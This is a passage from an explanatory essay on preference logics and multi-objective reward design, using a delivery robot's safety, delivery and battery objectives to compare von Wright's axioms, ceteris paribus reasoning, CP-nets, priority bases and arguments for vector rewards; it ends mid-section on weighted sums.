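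p ∧ q ≻ ¬p ∧ q

p ∧ ¬q ≻ ¬p ∧ ¬q

From ¬q ≻ q:

p ∧ ¬q ≻ p ∧ q

¬p ∧ ¬q ≻ ¬p ∧ q

The third and first of these comparisons form a chain:

p ∧ ¬q ≻ p ∧ q ≻ ¬p ∧ q

By transitivity, p ∧ ¬q ≻ ¬p ∧ q, so p ≻ q. If p is a delivery and q is a collision, this means that a delivery without a collision is better than a collision without a delivery, which is uncontroversial.

The hard choice is between a delivery with a collision (p ∧ q) and neither a delivery nor a collision (¬p ∧ ¬q). The four comparisons rank both outcomes below p ∧ ¬q and above ¬p ∧ q, but they are consistent with either order between the two. The premises therefore can't settle the conflict, and the designer has to add another. By expansion, "no collision is better than delivery" (¬q ≻ p) means exactly that ¬p ∧ ¬q ≻ p ∧ q, and p ≻ ¬q means the reverse.

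With all three objectives, amplification turns the premises S ≻ ¬S, D ≻ ¬D and E ≻ ¬E into 12 comparisons of complete outcomes. Transitivity extends these to the 19 pairs in which the objectives agree, leaving the nine conflicting pairs unranked. If the designer adds that safety is better than delivery, S ≻ D, expansion and amplification give 101 ≻ 011 and 100 ≻ 010. Since 101 ≻ 100, it follows that 101 ≻ 010. Adding D ≻ E as well settles eight of the nine conflicts. The exception is 100 against 011, the choice between only avoiding a collision and meeting both of the other objectives. The weights 4, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2 both satisfy all five premises but give rankings that differ only on this pair.

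A designer who wants 100 ≻ 011 can add S ≻ (D ∧ E), because distribution then ranks every outcome in which S holds and D and E don't both hold above 011. A designer who wants the opposite ranking can't write (D ∧ E) ≻ S, because that would require 011 ≻ 101, which contradicts S ≻ D. Expanding the statement by distribution reveals the contradiction, and the designer can state 011 ≻ 100 directly instead.

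### Van Dalen's four systems

Von Wright's method manipulates formulas without giving an account of what makes a preference statement true. Nicholas Rescher supplied the first such account, or semantics, in the 1960s by assigning each statement a real number as its value. *Variants of Rescher's semantics for preference logic and some completeness theorems* (van Dalen, 1974) generalised it. A measure m assigns every statement a value on a scale, where some values may be incomparable, and p ≻ q is true when m(p) is higher than m(q). Indifference means that neither statement is better.

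Van Dalen matched four sets of axioms to four kinds of measure. Each set is complete, meaning that every formula true under all measures of the matching kind can be proved from it.

| System | Axioms and rules for preference | Measures for which it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| PREFIR | Nothing is better than itself; ≻ is transitive | Any measure |
| PREF | The same, plus replacement of logically equivalent statements | Equivalent statements have equal values |
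| PREFL | PREF plus p ≻ q ∧ q ∼ r → p ≻ r | As for PREF, and any two values are comparable |
| PREFR | PREFL plus contraposition, p ≻ q → ¬q ≻ ¬p | As for PREFL, with real numbers as values and m(¬p) = −m(p) |

Van Dalen called the first semantics "irrational" because it allowed an agent to value "safe and delivered" above "delivered and safe". The last semantics is Rescher's. Since PREFL and PREFR assume a scale on which all values are comparable, one can accept a preference logic without rejecting numerical values.

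None of the four systems has expansion, distribution or amplification, but PREFR still derives the robot's p ≻ q. If p is better than ¬p, then m(p) is greater than −m(p), so m(p) is positive. Similarly, if ¬q is better than q, then m(q) is negative, so p is better than q. But PREFR doesn't connect the value of p ∧ ¬q with the values of p and q, so it doesn't even follow that a delivery without a collision is better than a collision without a delivery. Weaker axioms are easier to accept, but the designer has to specify more of the ranking by hand.

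### Contraposition and expansion

Logicians have never agreed on which axioms are right. Von Wright wrote in 1972 that there were "almost as many divergent opinions as there have been writers on the topic".

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa rejected both contraposition and expansion in 1966. In an example Cvetković quotes, they consider it better that there are happy Americans than that there are stones, because the first entails some pleasure and the second entails neither pleasure nor displeasure. By contraposition, it should be better that there are no stones than that there are no happy Americans. But neither of these entails pleasure or displeasure, so neither is better.

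Chisholm and Sosa's example against expansion compares "there are not three happy Greeks" with "there are two unhappy Romans". The first is better, since it is neutral and the second is bad. Expansion would then require a world with neither the happy Greeks nor the unhappy Romans to be better than a world with both. Chisholm and Sosa think the world with both is better, because it has three happy people and only two unhappy ones.

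Chisholm and Sosa proposed a logic that instead measures states of affairs against a neutral level. A state is indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation, and good if it is better than some indifferent state. This blocks the inference that worked for the robot. Von Wright's method ranks "no unhappy Romans" above "no happy Greeks" because the first is better than its negation and the second is worse than its negation, whereas Chisholm and Sosa treat both as neutral.

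Von Wright replied that these criticisms had not convinced him. The two sides are answering different questions. Chisholm and Sosa ask how good a state of affairs is in itself, judged by what it entails, while von Wright asks which of two states someone would rather have. On von Wright's reading, contraposition is hard to deny, because p ≻ q and ¬q ≻ ¬p describe the same choice. Van Benthem and colleagues mention a similar diagnosis by R. E. Jennings, who concluded that expansion is a principle of choice, not of preference. That conclusion is no objection to using expansion for the robot, because its designer wants to guide choices between complete runs.

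Contraposition can fail for a different reason if the agent judges statements by expected value. Suppose a parcel arrives early with probability 1%, on time with probability 90% and late with probability 9%, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0. Early is better than on time, so contraposition requires "not on time" to be better than "not early". But "not on time" means early or late, with an expected value of 1, while "not early" means on time or late, with an expected value of about 8.2, so "not early" is better.

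Suzuki's *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics* (2008) builds a logic on this reading, with models that contain probabilities and utilities. Completeness and transitivity are theorems of this logic, but contraposition and expansion are not. A designer who accepts expected utility should therefore apply expansion only when the preference is meant as a choice between p alone and q alone.

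### What "or" means

Disjunctive distribution has the same problem with risk. Suppose the robot can stay at its dock, which is worth 0, or take the busy corridor, which leads to a delivery either without a collision, worth 10, or with one, worth −40. If the chance of a collision is 10%, the corridor has an expected value of 5 and is better than the dock. But distribution would require both results to be better than the dock, and the collision is worse.

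Other logicians have read "or" more optimistically. In the system that R. M. Martin published in 1963, as Cvetković describes it, a person who prefers at least one of p and q to r also prefers "p or q" to r. Under this rule, the corridor is better than the dock because its best result is better, even if a collision is almost certain. Under expected value, the corridor is better only if the chance of a collision is below 20%.

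Bengt Hansson (1968), in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, examined several distribution axioms and found some of their consequences too peculiar to accept. He concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever. The simple version has the peculiar consequence that if delivery is better than no delivery, then delivery in a building that burns down is also better than no delivery. This follows because "delivered" is equivalent to "delivered and the building burns down, or delivered and it doesn't".

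A defender can reply that distribution was meant only for choices without risk, since von Wright separated those preferences from preferences under uncertainty. Van Benthem and colleagues suggest reading his comparisons as the ∀∀ relation, on which every situation of one kind is better than every situation of the other. Distribution then follows, which suits a designer who wants a guarantee. Few ordinary preferences are that strong, unless amplification first limits the comparison to situations that are otherwise alike. The situations that distribution compares in the burning building are not otherwise alike, because they differ in the fire as well as the delivery.

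Suzuki shows that expected value also violates a weaker principle, on which "p or q" can be better than r only if at least one of p and q is better than r. For example, three equally likely situations could be worth 1, 1 and −1, with p true in the first and third and q true in the second and third. Then p and q each average 0, but "p or q" averages 1/3 because it counts the bad situation only once. So "p or q" is better than an r that averages 0, although neither p nor q is.

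### When ties add up

A coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup and the next, which has one more grain, yet prefer the first cup to the last. This is a counterexample to the transitivity of indifference, and therefore to both of Halldén's theories. One response is to treat the ties as a failure to notice small differences in a ranking that is itself transitive. The other is to weaken the axiom while keeping strict preference transitive.

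Suppose the designer ignores differences in battery charge of 5 percentage points or less. A robot with 50% charge then ties with one at 54%, and 54% ties with 58%, but 58% is better than 50%. In general, x ≻ y if and only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than a fixed threshold. A ranking of this kind is a semiorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions under which a complete ranking of finitely many options has such a representation. For all w, x, y and z:

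x ≻ y ∧ y ≻ z → x ≻ w ∨ w ≻ z

x ≻ y ∧ z ≻ w → x ≻ w ∨ z ≻ y

The first condition holds because x is more than two thresholds above z, so no w can be within one threshold of both.

An interval order needs only the second condition. Each option has a range of values instead of a single value, and x ≻ y when the whole range of x lies above the whole range of y. Suppose three robots have exactly 70%, 60% and 50% charge, and a fourth has a faulty gauge that shows only that its charge is between 40% and 80%. The first three are ranked against each other, but the fourth ties with all of them. This violates the first condition, so no fixed threshold could produce this ordering.

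Von Wright went in the opposite direction in 1972. He replaced transitivity with a stronger principle, "value comparability":

x ≻ y → x ≻ z ∨ z ≻ y

Negative transitivity makes indifference transitive and simplifies the logic, but it forces the designer to rank some conflicting outcomes. Since 110 ≻ 100, 110 must be better than 001 or 001 must be better than 100. A designer who hasn't decided how battery compares with safety and delivery can't leave both pairs unranked.

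### Amplification and substitution

Amplification reflects how people commonly speak. Sven Ove Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that any round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price.

But many preferences depend on circumstances. van Benthem and colleagues discuss somebody who prefers red wine to white, except with fish. Under amplification, "red is better than white" is false for this person, because the preference would have to hold with fish too. The drinker can still write the exception into the statement by comparing red without fish to white without fish. That works when the exceptions are few and known in advance.

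A more technical difficulty is that amplification is incompatible with substitution, the rule that lets a logician replace a letter in a theorem with any other statement. Suppose p ≻ q, and substitute "neither p nor q" for r. Amplification then requires

(p ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q)

Both sides are contradictions, so they are logically equivalent. Replacing one with the other gives a statement that is better than itself, which violates asymmetry. So if substitution were unrestricted, nobody could prefer one thing to another.

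Von Wright's restriction to letters that don't occur in p or q avoids the contradiction, but it also removes a rule that most logics have and makes the results depend on the designer's choice of letters. If the robot's designer adds a letter for "the recipient signed for the parcel", amplifying "delivered is better than not delivered" produces a comparison with a parcel that the recipient signed for but never received. The method gives sensible answers only if the letters stand for properties that can vary independently, as S, D and E do.

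## How preference logics rank conflicting objectives

Von Wright gave rules for deriving some preference statements from others. Later logicians explained what makes a statement such as "safety is better than delivery" true by starting with a ranking of complete outcomes and using it to define preferences between objectives. A designer usually has to do the reverse and construct a ranking of outcomes from a few statements about objectives. Logicians have developed several methods for this too.

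### Outcomes as possible worlds

A possible-worlds model consists of a set of worlds, a relation ⪰ between them, and a valuation, which fixes the letters that are true in each world. For the robot, the worlds are the eight outcomes, and the letter D is true in 110 and false in 101. Van Benthem and colleagues require ⪰ to be reflexive and transitive but not complete, so a model can contain incomparable outcomes. Their language adds three operators to propositional logic:

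- ◇⪰φ is true in an outcome x if φ is true in some outcome at least as good as x.
- ◇≻φ is true in x if φ is true in some outcome strictly better than x.
- ◇φ is true if φ is true in some outcome, however good or bad.

The formula □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ and means that φ is true in every outcome.

Suppose the designer ranks S first, then D, then E. In outcome 100, ◇≻D is true because 110 is better and includes a delivery, while ◇≻¬S is false because every outcome with a collision is worse. The language can also specify how a single conflict is resolved. The formula □[(¬S ∧ D ∧ E) → ◇≻(S ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬E)] is true exactly when 100 ≻ 011, meaning that satisfying S alone is better than satisfying D and E without S.

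The operator ◇≻ lets the language express something that its other operators cannot, even though strict preference is defined using only ⪰. Suppose that two runs satisfy the same letters, but one is better because it is faster, and the language has no letter for speed. The statement "there is a strictly better outcome" is true in the slower run. It is false in a model that contains just one such run, yet every formula without ◇≻ has the same truth value in both models.

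The main axioms describe how the operators interact.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ → ◇⪰φ | Every outcome is at least as good as itself. |
| ◇⪰◇⪰φ → ◇⪰φ | "At least as good" is transitive. |
| ◇≻φ → ◇⪰φ | A strictly better outcome is at least as good. |
| ◇⪰◇≻φ → ◇≻φ and ◇≻◇⪰φ → ◇≻φ | Two steps up the ranking, one of them strict, lead to a strictly better outcome. |
| φ ∧ ◇⪰ψ → ◇≻ψ ∨ ◇⪰(ψ ∧ ◇⪰φ) | If y is at least as good as x, then either y is strictly better or x is at least as good as y too. |
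| ◇⪰φ → ◇φ | An outcome at least as good as this one is one of the outcomes. |

These axioms, together with the standard axioms and rules for modal operators, prove exactly the formulas that are true in all such models. They are much less controversial than expansion or amplification because they describe only the properties that every reflexive and transitive ranking has, so the designer still has to supply the ranking.

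### From outcomes to objectives

Preference lifting, the step from single outcomes to sets of outcomes, has several versions. Two of the most common are:

- φ ≻∀∀ ψ: every outcome with φ is strictly better than every outcome with ψ.
- φ ≻∀∃ ψ: for every outcome with ψ, there is a strictly better outcome with φ.

Both definitions put the preferred proposition on the left. Van Benthem and colleagues put it on the right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it on different sides in two definitions of ∀∃, so readers comparing sources have to check the direction each time.

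If 111 is the best outcome, neither definition, taken literally, makes S better than D, because 111 satisfies both and no outcome is strictly better than it. The comparison makes sense only after expansion, which sets "safe but undelivered" (101 and 100) against "delivered with a collision" (011 and 010). The two definitions can disagree even after expansion.

| Reading of "S is preferred to D" | What it requires | Weights 4, 2, 1 (100 ≻ 011) | Weights 4, 3, 2 (011 ≻ 100) |
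|---|---|---|---|
| ∀∀ | 101 and 100 are each better than both 011 and 010 | true | false |
| ∀∃ | Something in {101, 100} is better than 011, and something in it is better than 010 | true | true |

When the ranking is complete, the ∀∃ reading compares the best safe outcome, 101, with the best unsafe one, 011. The ∀∀ reading compares the worst safe outcome, 100, with 011. If a designer intends "safety before delivery" in the ∀∃ sense, the rule therefore doesn't determine what the robot should do when its only options are 100 and 011.

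Other liftings fall between these or are weaker. One prefers φ to ψ whenever some φ-outcome is better than some ψ-outcome. Under the weights 4, 3, 2, it ranks S above D (101 ≻ 011) and also D above S (011 ≻ 100), which doesn't help the robot choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter proposal by Shi and Sun (2021). In a complete ranking, it makes φ at least as good as ψ when the best φ-outcome is at least as good as the best ψ-outcome and the worst φ-outcome is at least as good as the worst ψ-outcome. Safety also passes this test under the weights 4, 3, 2, since 101 is better than 011 and 100 is better than 010.

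The modal language can define φ ≻∀∃ ψ as □(ψ → ◇≻φ), whether or not the ranking is complete. For ∀∀, van Benthem and colleagues use a formula equivalent to □(φ → ¬◇⪰ψ), which means that no ψ-outcome is at least as good as any φ-outcome. If the ranking is complete, every φ-outcome is then better than every ψ-outcome. But if the designer has left all nine conflicts unranked, the formula makes safety better than delivery and delivery better than safety.

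Van Benthem and colleagues prove that no formula of the language can express ∀∀ preference, where every q-outcome is better than every p-outcome, if some outcomes are left unranked against each other. They compare two models. The first has one q-outcome that is better than one p-outcome. The second has two copies of that pair, with no comparisons between the copies. The same formulas are true in both models, but the ∀∀ preference holds only in the first. A designer who wants to state ∀∀ preferences in this language therefore has to rank every pair of outcomes or add further operators.

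### All else being equal

Without some restriction, the ∀∀ reading can't express that the robot has three objectives. If every safe outcome is better than every unsafe one, then 100 ≻ 010, but if every delivery is better than every failure to deliver, then 010 ≻ 100. So the designer can prefer at most one objective to its negation in this sense. The ∀∃ reading is too permissive. As long as 111 is the best outcome, saving battery counts as better than draining it, even for a designer who would rather drain the battery in every other case.

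In 1994, the computer scientists Doyle and Wellman proposed dividing the outcomes into classes that are equal in the relevant respects and comparing outcomes only within each class. A preference that holds within every class is a ceteris paribus preference, Latin for "other things being equal". For "delivery is better than no delivery", holding S and E equal gives four classes: {111, 101}, {110, 100}, {011, 001} and {010, 000}. The designer only has to accept that delivery is better within each class. The other two objectives work the same way, and the three preferences no longer contradict each other.

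Van Benthem and colleagues build this idea into their operators. Let Γ be the set of formulas to hold equal. Then ⟨Γ⟩⪰φ is true in x if φ is true in some outcome that is at least as good as x and agrees with x on every formula in Γ. There are matching operators for strict preference and for agreement alone. If Γ is empty, these are the three operators of the basic language. If Γ is finite, one can also translate them back by listing cases. With only E held equal, for example, ⟨E⟩⪰φ means

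(E ∧ ◇⪰(E ∧ φ)) ∨ (¬E ∧ ◇⪰(¬E ∧ φ))

For a finite Γ, the new operators add no expressive power, because any statement that uses them can be translated into one that doesn't. The translation needs up to 2ⁿ cases for n formulas, so the operators keep statements short. They also make explicit what the speaker is holding equal.

This semantics supports some of von Wright's principles better than others. Van Benthem and colleagues find that distribution and amplification are valid for a fixed Γ, and that asymmetry and transitivity fail only for statements that are true in no outcome. Expansion is valid in only one direction. If p and q are both true in the only outcome, then "p without q is better than q without p" is trivially true because there is nothing to compare, but "p is better than q" would require the outcome to be better than itself. Transitivity can also fail if Γ changes between statements,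 as it can in von Wright's system, which holds equal the letters a statement doesn't mention.

Three letters are enough for the robot, but everyday preferences require holding many more conditions equal. Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, point out that someone who prefers white wine to red need not prefer white wine during a beating to red wine with a book on the deck. The list of such conditions has no obvious end, so Γ is typically infinite. The axioms of van Benthem and colleagues cover only the finite case. With an infinite Γ, a set of premises can be contradictory even though every finite part of it is consistent. A proof uses finitely many premises, so no ordinary proof system can derive every such contradiction. Seligman and Girard get a simple set of axioms by relaxing the semantics so that agreeing on Γ is still necessary for two outcomes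 to count as equal, but no longer sufficient.

"Ceteris paribus" can also mean "other things being normal". The earlier preference for red wine, except with fish, is an example. The logic can express this reading, but someone has to list the normal conditions.

### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, lets a designer make exceptions systematically. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the preference over the second depends on the value of the first. Each variable has a table that ranks its values, all else being equal, for every combination of values of the variables with arrows into it.

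Suppose the robot's designer wants to rank combinations of three settings: the route (quiet or busy), the speed (fast or slow) and a warning beeper (on or off).

| Variable | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Route | nothing | quiet ≻ busy |
| Speed | route | on a quiet route, fast ≻ slow; on a busy route, slow ≻ fast |
| Beeper | speed | at high speed, on ≻ off; at low speed, off ≻ on |

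Each line of a table ranks outcomes that differ in one variable. For example, "quiet, fast, on" is better than "quiet, fast, off" because the beeper should be on at high speed. One outcome is better than another if a chain of such changes, each an improvement, leads from the worse to the better. Working down from the best outcome gives:

1. Quiet, fast, on
2. Quiet, fast, off
3. Quiet, slow, off
4. Quiet, slow, on; and busy, slow, off
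5. Busy, slow, on
6. Busy, fast, on
7. Busy, fast, off

The five preferences in the tables settle 27 of the 28 pairs, all but the one on line 4. "Quiet, slow, on" has the better route, but the wrong speed for that route and the wrong beeper setting for that speed. "Busy, slow, off" has the worse route, but the right settings for it. Improvements from either one lead only to outcomes on lines 1 to 3, so neither is better than the other. They aren't tied either, because the designer has given no reason to treat them as equals.

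The network also implies priorities that the designer never stated. Violating only the beeper preference (line 2) is better than violating only the speed preference (line 3), which is better than violating only the route preference ("busy, slow, off"). This order comes from the arrows, so a designer who drew them only to record which settings go together should check whether the order is right.

CP-nets are less useful for the robot's original conflicts. If meeting each objective is always better than missing it, the network gives the same 19 comparisons as before and leaves all nine conflicts unranked. Adding arrows doesn't change this, because a table ranks the values of one variable and can't represent S as more important than D.

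### Priority bases and priority graphs

A priority base states directly which objectives matter more. The logician Fenrong Liu developed the idea from 2008, partly with Dick de Jongh, and writes the order of importance with the sign ≫. Of two outcomes, the better one is the one that has the first property on which they differ. The base S ≫ D ≫ E therefore generates the same ranking as the weights 4, 2 and 1:

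111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 011 ≻ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000

A priority base doesn't have to give any single objective absolute priority, because the properties on the list can be compound. If the designer puts "at least two objectives met" in front of S ≫ D ≫ E, the ranking becomes:

111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 011 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000

The weights 4, 3 and 2 also produce this ranking. Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a priority base that generates it. One such base lists, for each level of the ranking, the property of being at least that good. If x is better than y, x has some property on this list that y lacks, and y has none that x lacks. But this list only restates the ranking, so a priority base is useful when a short list of meaningful properties generates the same ranking.

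A designer who can't rank all the objectives can use a priority graph, which allows some of them to be unordered. Suppose S comes first, with D and E below it and unordered relative to each other. S settles the seven conflicts in which only one outcome is safe. The other two conflicts, 110 against 101 and 010 against 001, are choices between a delivery and battery charge, and the graph leaves the outcomes in each pair incomparable. If all three objectives are unordered, all nine conflicts remain unresolved.

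Priorities also make a ranking easier to revise. Suppose the designer adds a new objective, "keep the fire exits clear". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three places to put it:

- At the top, every outcome with clear exits becomes better than every outcome without them, and the old ranking continues to apply within each group.
- At the bottom, the new objective only breaks ties.
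- Beside the existing priorities, it cancels any comparison that ranked an outcome with blocked exits at least as high as one with clear exits.

Adding a priority in these ways corresponds to a definite change in the ranking of outcomes, but deleting one may not. For instance, S ≫ D ≫ E and S ≫ D ≫ E ≫ (S ∧ D) generate the same ranking, because outcomes that tie on S and D also tie on S ∧ D. If the designer deletes S from the top of each list, the shorter list ranks 110 and 010 equally, while the longer one still ranks 110 higher. A designer who might later remove an objective should therefore keep the list of priorities as well as the ranking.

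### Logics with priorities in the language

In *Reasoning About Multi-Attribute Preferences*, Hindriks, Jonker and Visser consider the ∀∀ relation too strong for most comparisons between objects with several properties. Their multi-attribute preference logic has names for the objects and a way to state which properties matter more. It can define three rules for comparing objects, and these rules rank the robot's outcomes differently when S matters most and E least.

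| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Compare on the most important objective where the outcomes differ | 111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 011 ≻ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000 |
| Compare the most important objective that each outcome meets | 111 ∼ 110 ∼ 101 ∼ 100 ≻ 011 ∼ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000 |
| Compare the most important objective that each outcome misses | 111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ∼ 100 ≻ 011 ∼ 010 ∼ 001 ∼ 000 |

All three rules rank 100 above 011. But a robot that looks only at the most important objective met has no reason to deliver anything once it has avoided a collision, and one that looks only at the most important objective missed has no reason to deliver anything after a collision. Comparing outcomes on the most important objective where they differ avoids both problems, and it never reverses a strict preference that either of the other rules gives.

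The logic represents each property as a cluster of worlds and ranks more important clusters higher. Each object has one copy in every cluster whose property it has. Under the first-difference rule, object i is better than object j if some cluster contains a copy of i but not of j, and every more important cluster contains copies of both or neither. Because this definition is a formula of the logic, one can use the logic to prove general facts about the rules as well as to apply the rules to particular objects.

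Charalambidis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020), in *Lexicographic Logic*, turn ≫ into a connective like "and" or "or". In classical logic a formula is true or false, but here it can be true or false to different degrees. The value of a formula is a list built from T (true), F (false) and 0:

- If φ and ψ both have the value [T], so does φ ≫ ψ.
- If both have the value [F], so does φ ≫ ψ.
- In every other case, the value is a 0, followed by the list for φ and then the list for ψ.

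The order of two lists depends on the first place where they differ, with F lower than 0 and 0 lower than T. In outcome 110, for example, D ≫ E has the value [0, T, F], so S ≫ (D ≫ E) has the value [0, T, 0, T, F]. The zeros record how the formula is bracketed. Without them, S ≫ (D ≫ E) and (S ≫ D) ≫ E would have the same value in 100, although the designer's main requirement is fully met under one formula and only partly met under the other.

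Each list also corresponds to a fraction in which each entry counts as 1, −1 or 0 and each place is worth a third of the one before it.

| Outcome | Value of S ≫ (D ≫ E) | As a number |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | [T] | 1 |
| 110 | [0, T, 0, T, F] | 29/81 |
| 101 | [0, T, 0, F, T] | 25/81 |
| 100 | [0, T, F] | 18/81 |
| 011 | [0, F, T] | −18/81 |
| 010 | [0, F, 0, T, F] | −25/81 |
| 001 | [0, F, 0, F, T] | −29/81 |
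| 000 | [F] | −1 |

Charalambidis and colleagues prove that the operator ≫ always respects lexicographic priority, even between formulas that already contain ≫. The logic's truth values form a countable set of fractions rather than a continuous scale, so this result is consistent with Debreu's theorem that no utility function represents a lexicographic order on the plane.

Other connectives can be defined using ≫. "D, and if possible E" is D ≫ (D ∧ E), so saving battery without a delivery gets no credit. "D, or at least E" is (D ∨ E) ≫ D, so saving battery alone gets some credit, but less than a delivery.

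Only the order of the numbers has meaning, although they look like utilities. Suppose someone used them to calculate expected utility for the robot's earlier choice between a certain 100 and a risky course that leads to 011 if there is a collision and 111 otherwise. The risky course would be better whenever the chance of a collision was below 7/11, or about 64%. But the designer wrote only that safety comes first, and Charalambidis and colleagues suggest the numbers for ranking database query results, where no gambles arise.

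### A logic built on utilities

Other logicians start from utilities and use logic to reason about them. In *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014), Osherson and Weinstein summarise the simplest version of a logic they published in 2012. Each world has a real-valued utility. An agent prefers φ to ψ if the closest world where φ is true (the one most like the actual world) has a higher utility than the closest world where ψ is true.

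Preferences in this logic depend on the agent's situation. Suppose the nearest world is one that changes no more of the robot's objectives than necessary, and the utilities follow the ranking S, then D, then E. In 000, the robot's designer prefers S to D because 100 is better than 010. In 100, the nearest world with S is 100 itself and the nearest world with D is 110, so the designer prefers D to S. The robot is already safe, and a delivery would be an improvement. In the same sense, a cat owner who would like to have a dog too prefers having a dog to having a cat.

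The full version has a separate utility scale for each reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of deciding whether to install a fire alarm. Installing it is better on the safety scale, but not installing it may be better on the cost scale. Both preferences can be true at once because they have different subscripts, and a further preference can take both scales into account. For the robot, separate scales could measure safety, delivery and energy, much like the components of a vector reward. The designer could then state how each policy does on each scale and reason about these statements separately from the overall verdict. A designer can therefore use preference logic and numerical utility together.

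Even with utilities in the model, the preference statements don't express how much better one world is than another. On a single scale, φ ≻ ψ is true if the φ-world has higher utility than the ψ-world, whether by 1 or by 1,000. The size of the difference matters only when the designer combines scales, for example by adding them, and then the designer has to choose units, as in any weighted sum.

These logics also leave out probability. To evaluate the shortcut, Osherson and Weinstein's semantics selects one world in which the robot takes it. If that world is 111, the 10% chance of a collision has no effect on the comparison. De Jongh and Liu extend priority bases to cases of incomplete information, but they use beliefs that an agent either has or lacks. In their example, Alice cares most about price, believes that one apartment is cheap, and knows nothing about the price of another. She prefers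 the one she believes is cheap, however likely the other is to be cheap too.

Preference lifting can compare the shortcut and the detour as sets of possible outcomes, {111, 011} for the shortcut and {110} for the detour. Under S ≫ D ≫ E, neither route is better on the ∀∀ reading. The ∀∃ reading favours the shortcut because of its best outcome, and a rule that compares worst outcomes favours the detour. All three results are the same whether the chance of a collision is one in a million or 99%.

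## The case for keeping objectives as separate numbers

A vector reward takes probabilities into account, unlike preference lifting, and the designer doesn't have to say how many deliveries a collision is worth. Its defenders therefore take a middle position, measuring every objective numerically without adding the numbers up in the reward. Either someone compares the policies later, or the agent compares them by a rule other than addition.

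### When the weights are missing

Roijers and colleagues describe two steps for replacing a vector reward with a scalar. The designer chooses a function f that turns a policy's expected returns into one number, then finds a scalar reward for each timestep so that the policy's expected return equals that number. Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which one of these steps causes trouble.

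Keeping objectives separate is useful when the planner doesn't know their weights during training but will know them when it is time to act. For example, a public transport system has to limit both travel times and pollution. Both can be converted into money, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The planner can instead compute, once, a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible price, then look up the policy for each day's price.

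In the second case, nobody can state the weights at all. For example, a new train line would make the system more efficient but block a beautiful view, and the committee that has to decide is divided. Someone could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find hypothetical trade-offs much harder to weigh than actual alternatives. The planner should therefore discard the policies that no weights would favour and let the committee choose from the rest.

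In the third case, the designer knows f, but f is not a weighted sum. Suppose f takes the smaller of two totals, and the agent has to choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), because (7, 7) beats (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), because (5, 5) beats (9, 4). The right action depends on the past, so the designer can't specify it with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The designer can fix this by including the running totals in the state, but there may then be too many states to manage.

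Roijers and colleagues still assume that whoever chooses the policy to run reduces each vector to a single utility, perhaps without noticing. They therefore disagree with defenders of scalar reward mainly about when this reduction has to happen.

### Changing priorities and reusing what the agent learned

Vamplew and colleagues object more strongly in their reply to Silver and colleagues, arguing that an agent that sees only a total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. For example, when the designer lowers the delivery robot's collision penalty from 50 to 20, the shortcut becomes preferable to the detour. The robot can recalculate the totals and switch at once if it has stored each route's three expected returns, but it has to learn again if it has stored only the totals.

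Separate numbers also let the agent learn about objectives that don't matter yet. The robot can keep improving its estimates of battery use while that objective has a weight of zero, then use them when electricity becomes expensive.

An agent with a scalar reward can adapt to different weights if the designer includes the current weights in its observations and trains it on many sets of them. But to recompute the reward for each set, the designer must already have a separate number for each objective.

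Vamplew and colleagues also consider whether an agent trained on a single scalar reward could develop objectives of its own. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet animals evolved separate drives for food, water and company. They answer that a computational agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop such objectives, and that it would be more practical for engineers to build them in. They also expect a vector of rewards to be easier to write than a single reward that captures every factor.

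Their last argument is that keeping objectives separate makes a system easier to oversee. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system estimates each objective separately, it can detect that it lacks information about which trade-off people want, and ask someone or shut down. Afterwards, an engineer can check which trade-off it made, whereas a single total would show only that the chosen action scored highest.

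These are good reasons to record objectives separately, but they don't show that a scalar fails to express what the designer wants at any given moment. A designer could log the vector and still train on a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues need their argument about non-linear utility to object to that practice. They argue that some policies people want aren't optimal under any set of weights.

### Pareto fronts and their concave parts

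One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the shortcut and the detour are the robot's only options, both are on the Pareto front.

Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. The first has only one mineral, the second has only another, and the third has smaller amounts of both. Let the expected yields be (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three policies are on the Pareto front, and the owner prefers the third because different clients want different minerals.

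If the first mineral has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the second has a weight of 1 − w, the three policies score 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. At least one of the two weights is always a half or more, so either the first or the second policy scores at least 1.5, and the third never scores highest.

On a graph with one mineral on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards until it reaches the last policy. The line from (3, 0) to (0, 3) passes through (1.5, 1.5), so (1, 1) lies behind it, in a concave part of the front. Whatever the weights, a line moving outwards passes (1, 1) before it has passed both of the other points, so maximising the sum never selects (1, 1). If the third place yielded (2, 2) instead, that point would lie beyond the line from (3, 0) to (0, 3), and equal weights would select it.

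Defenders of the weighted sum have several answers:

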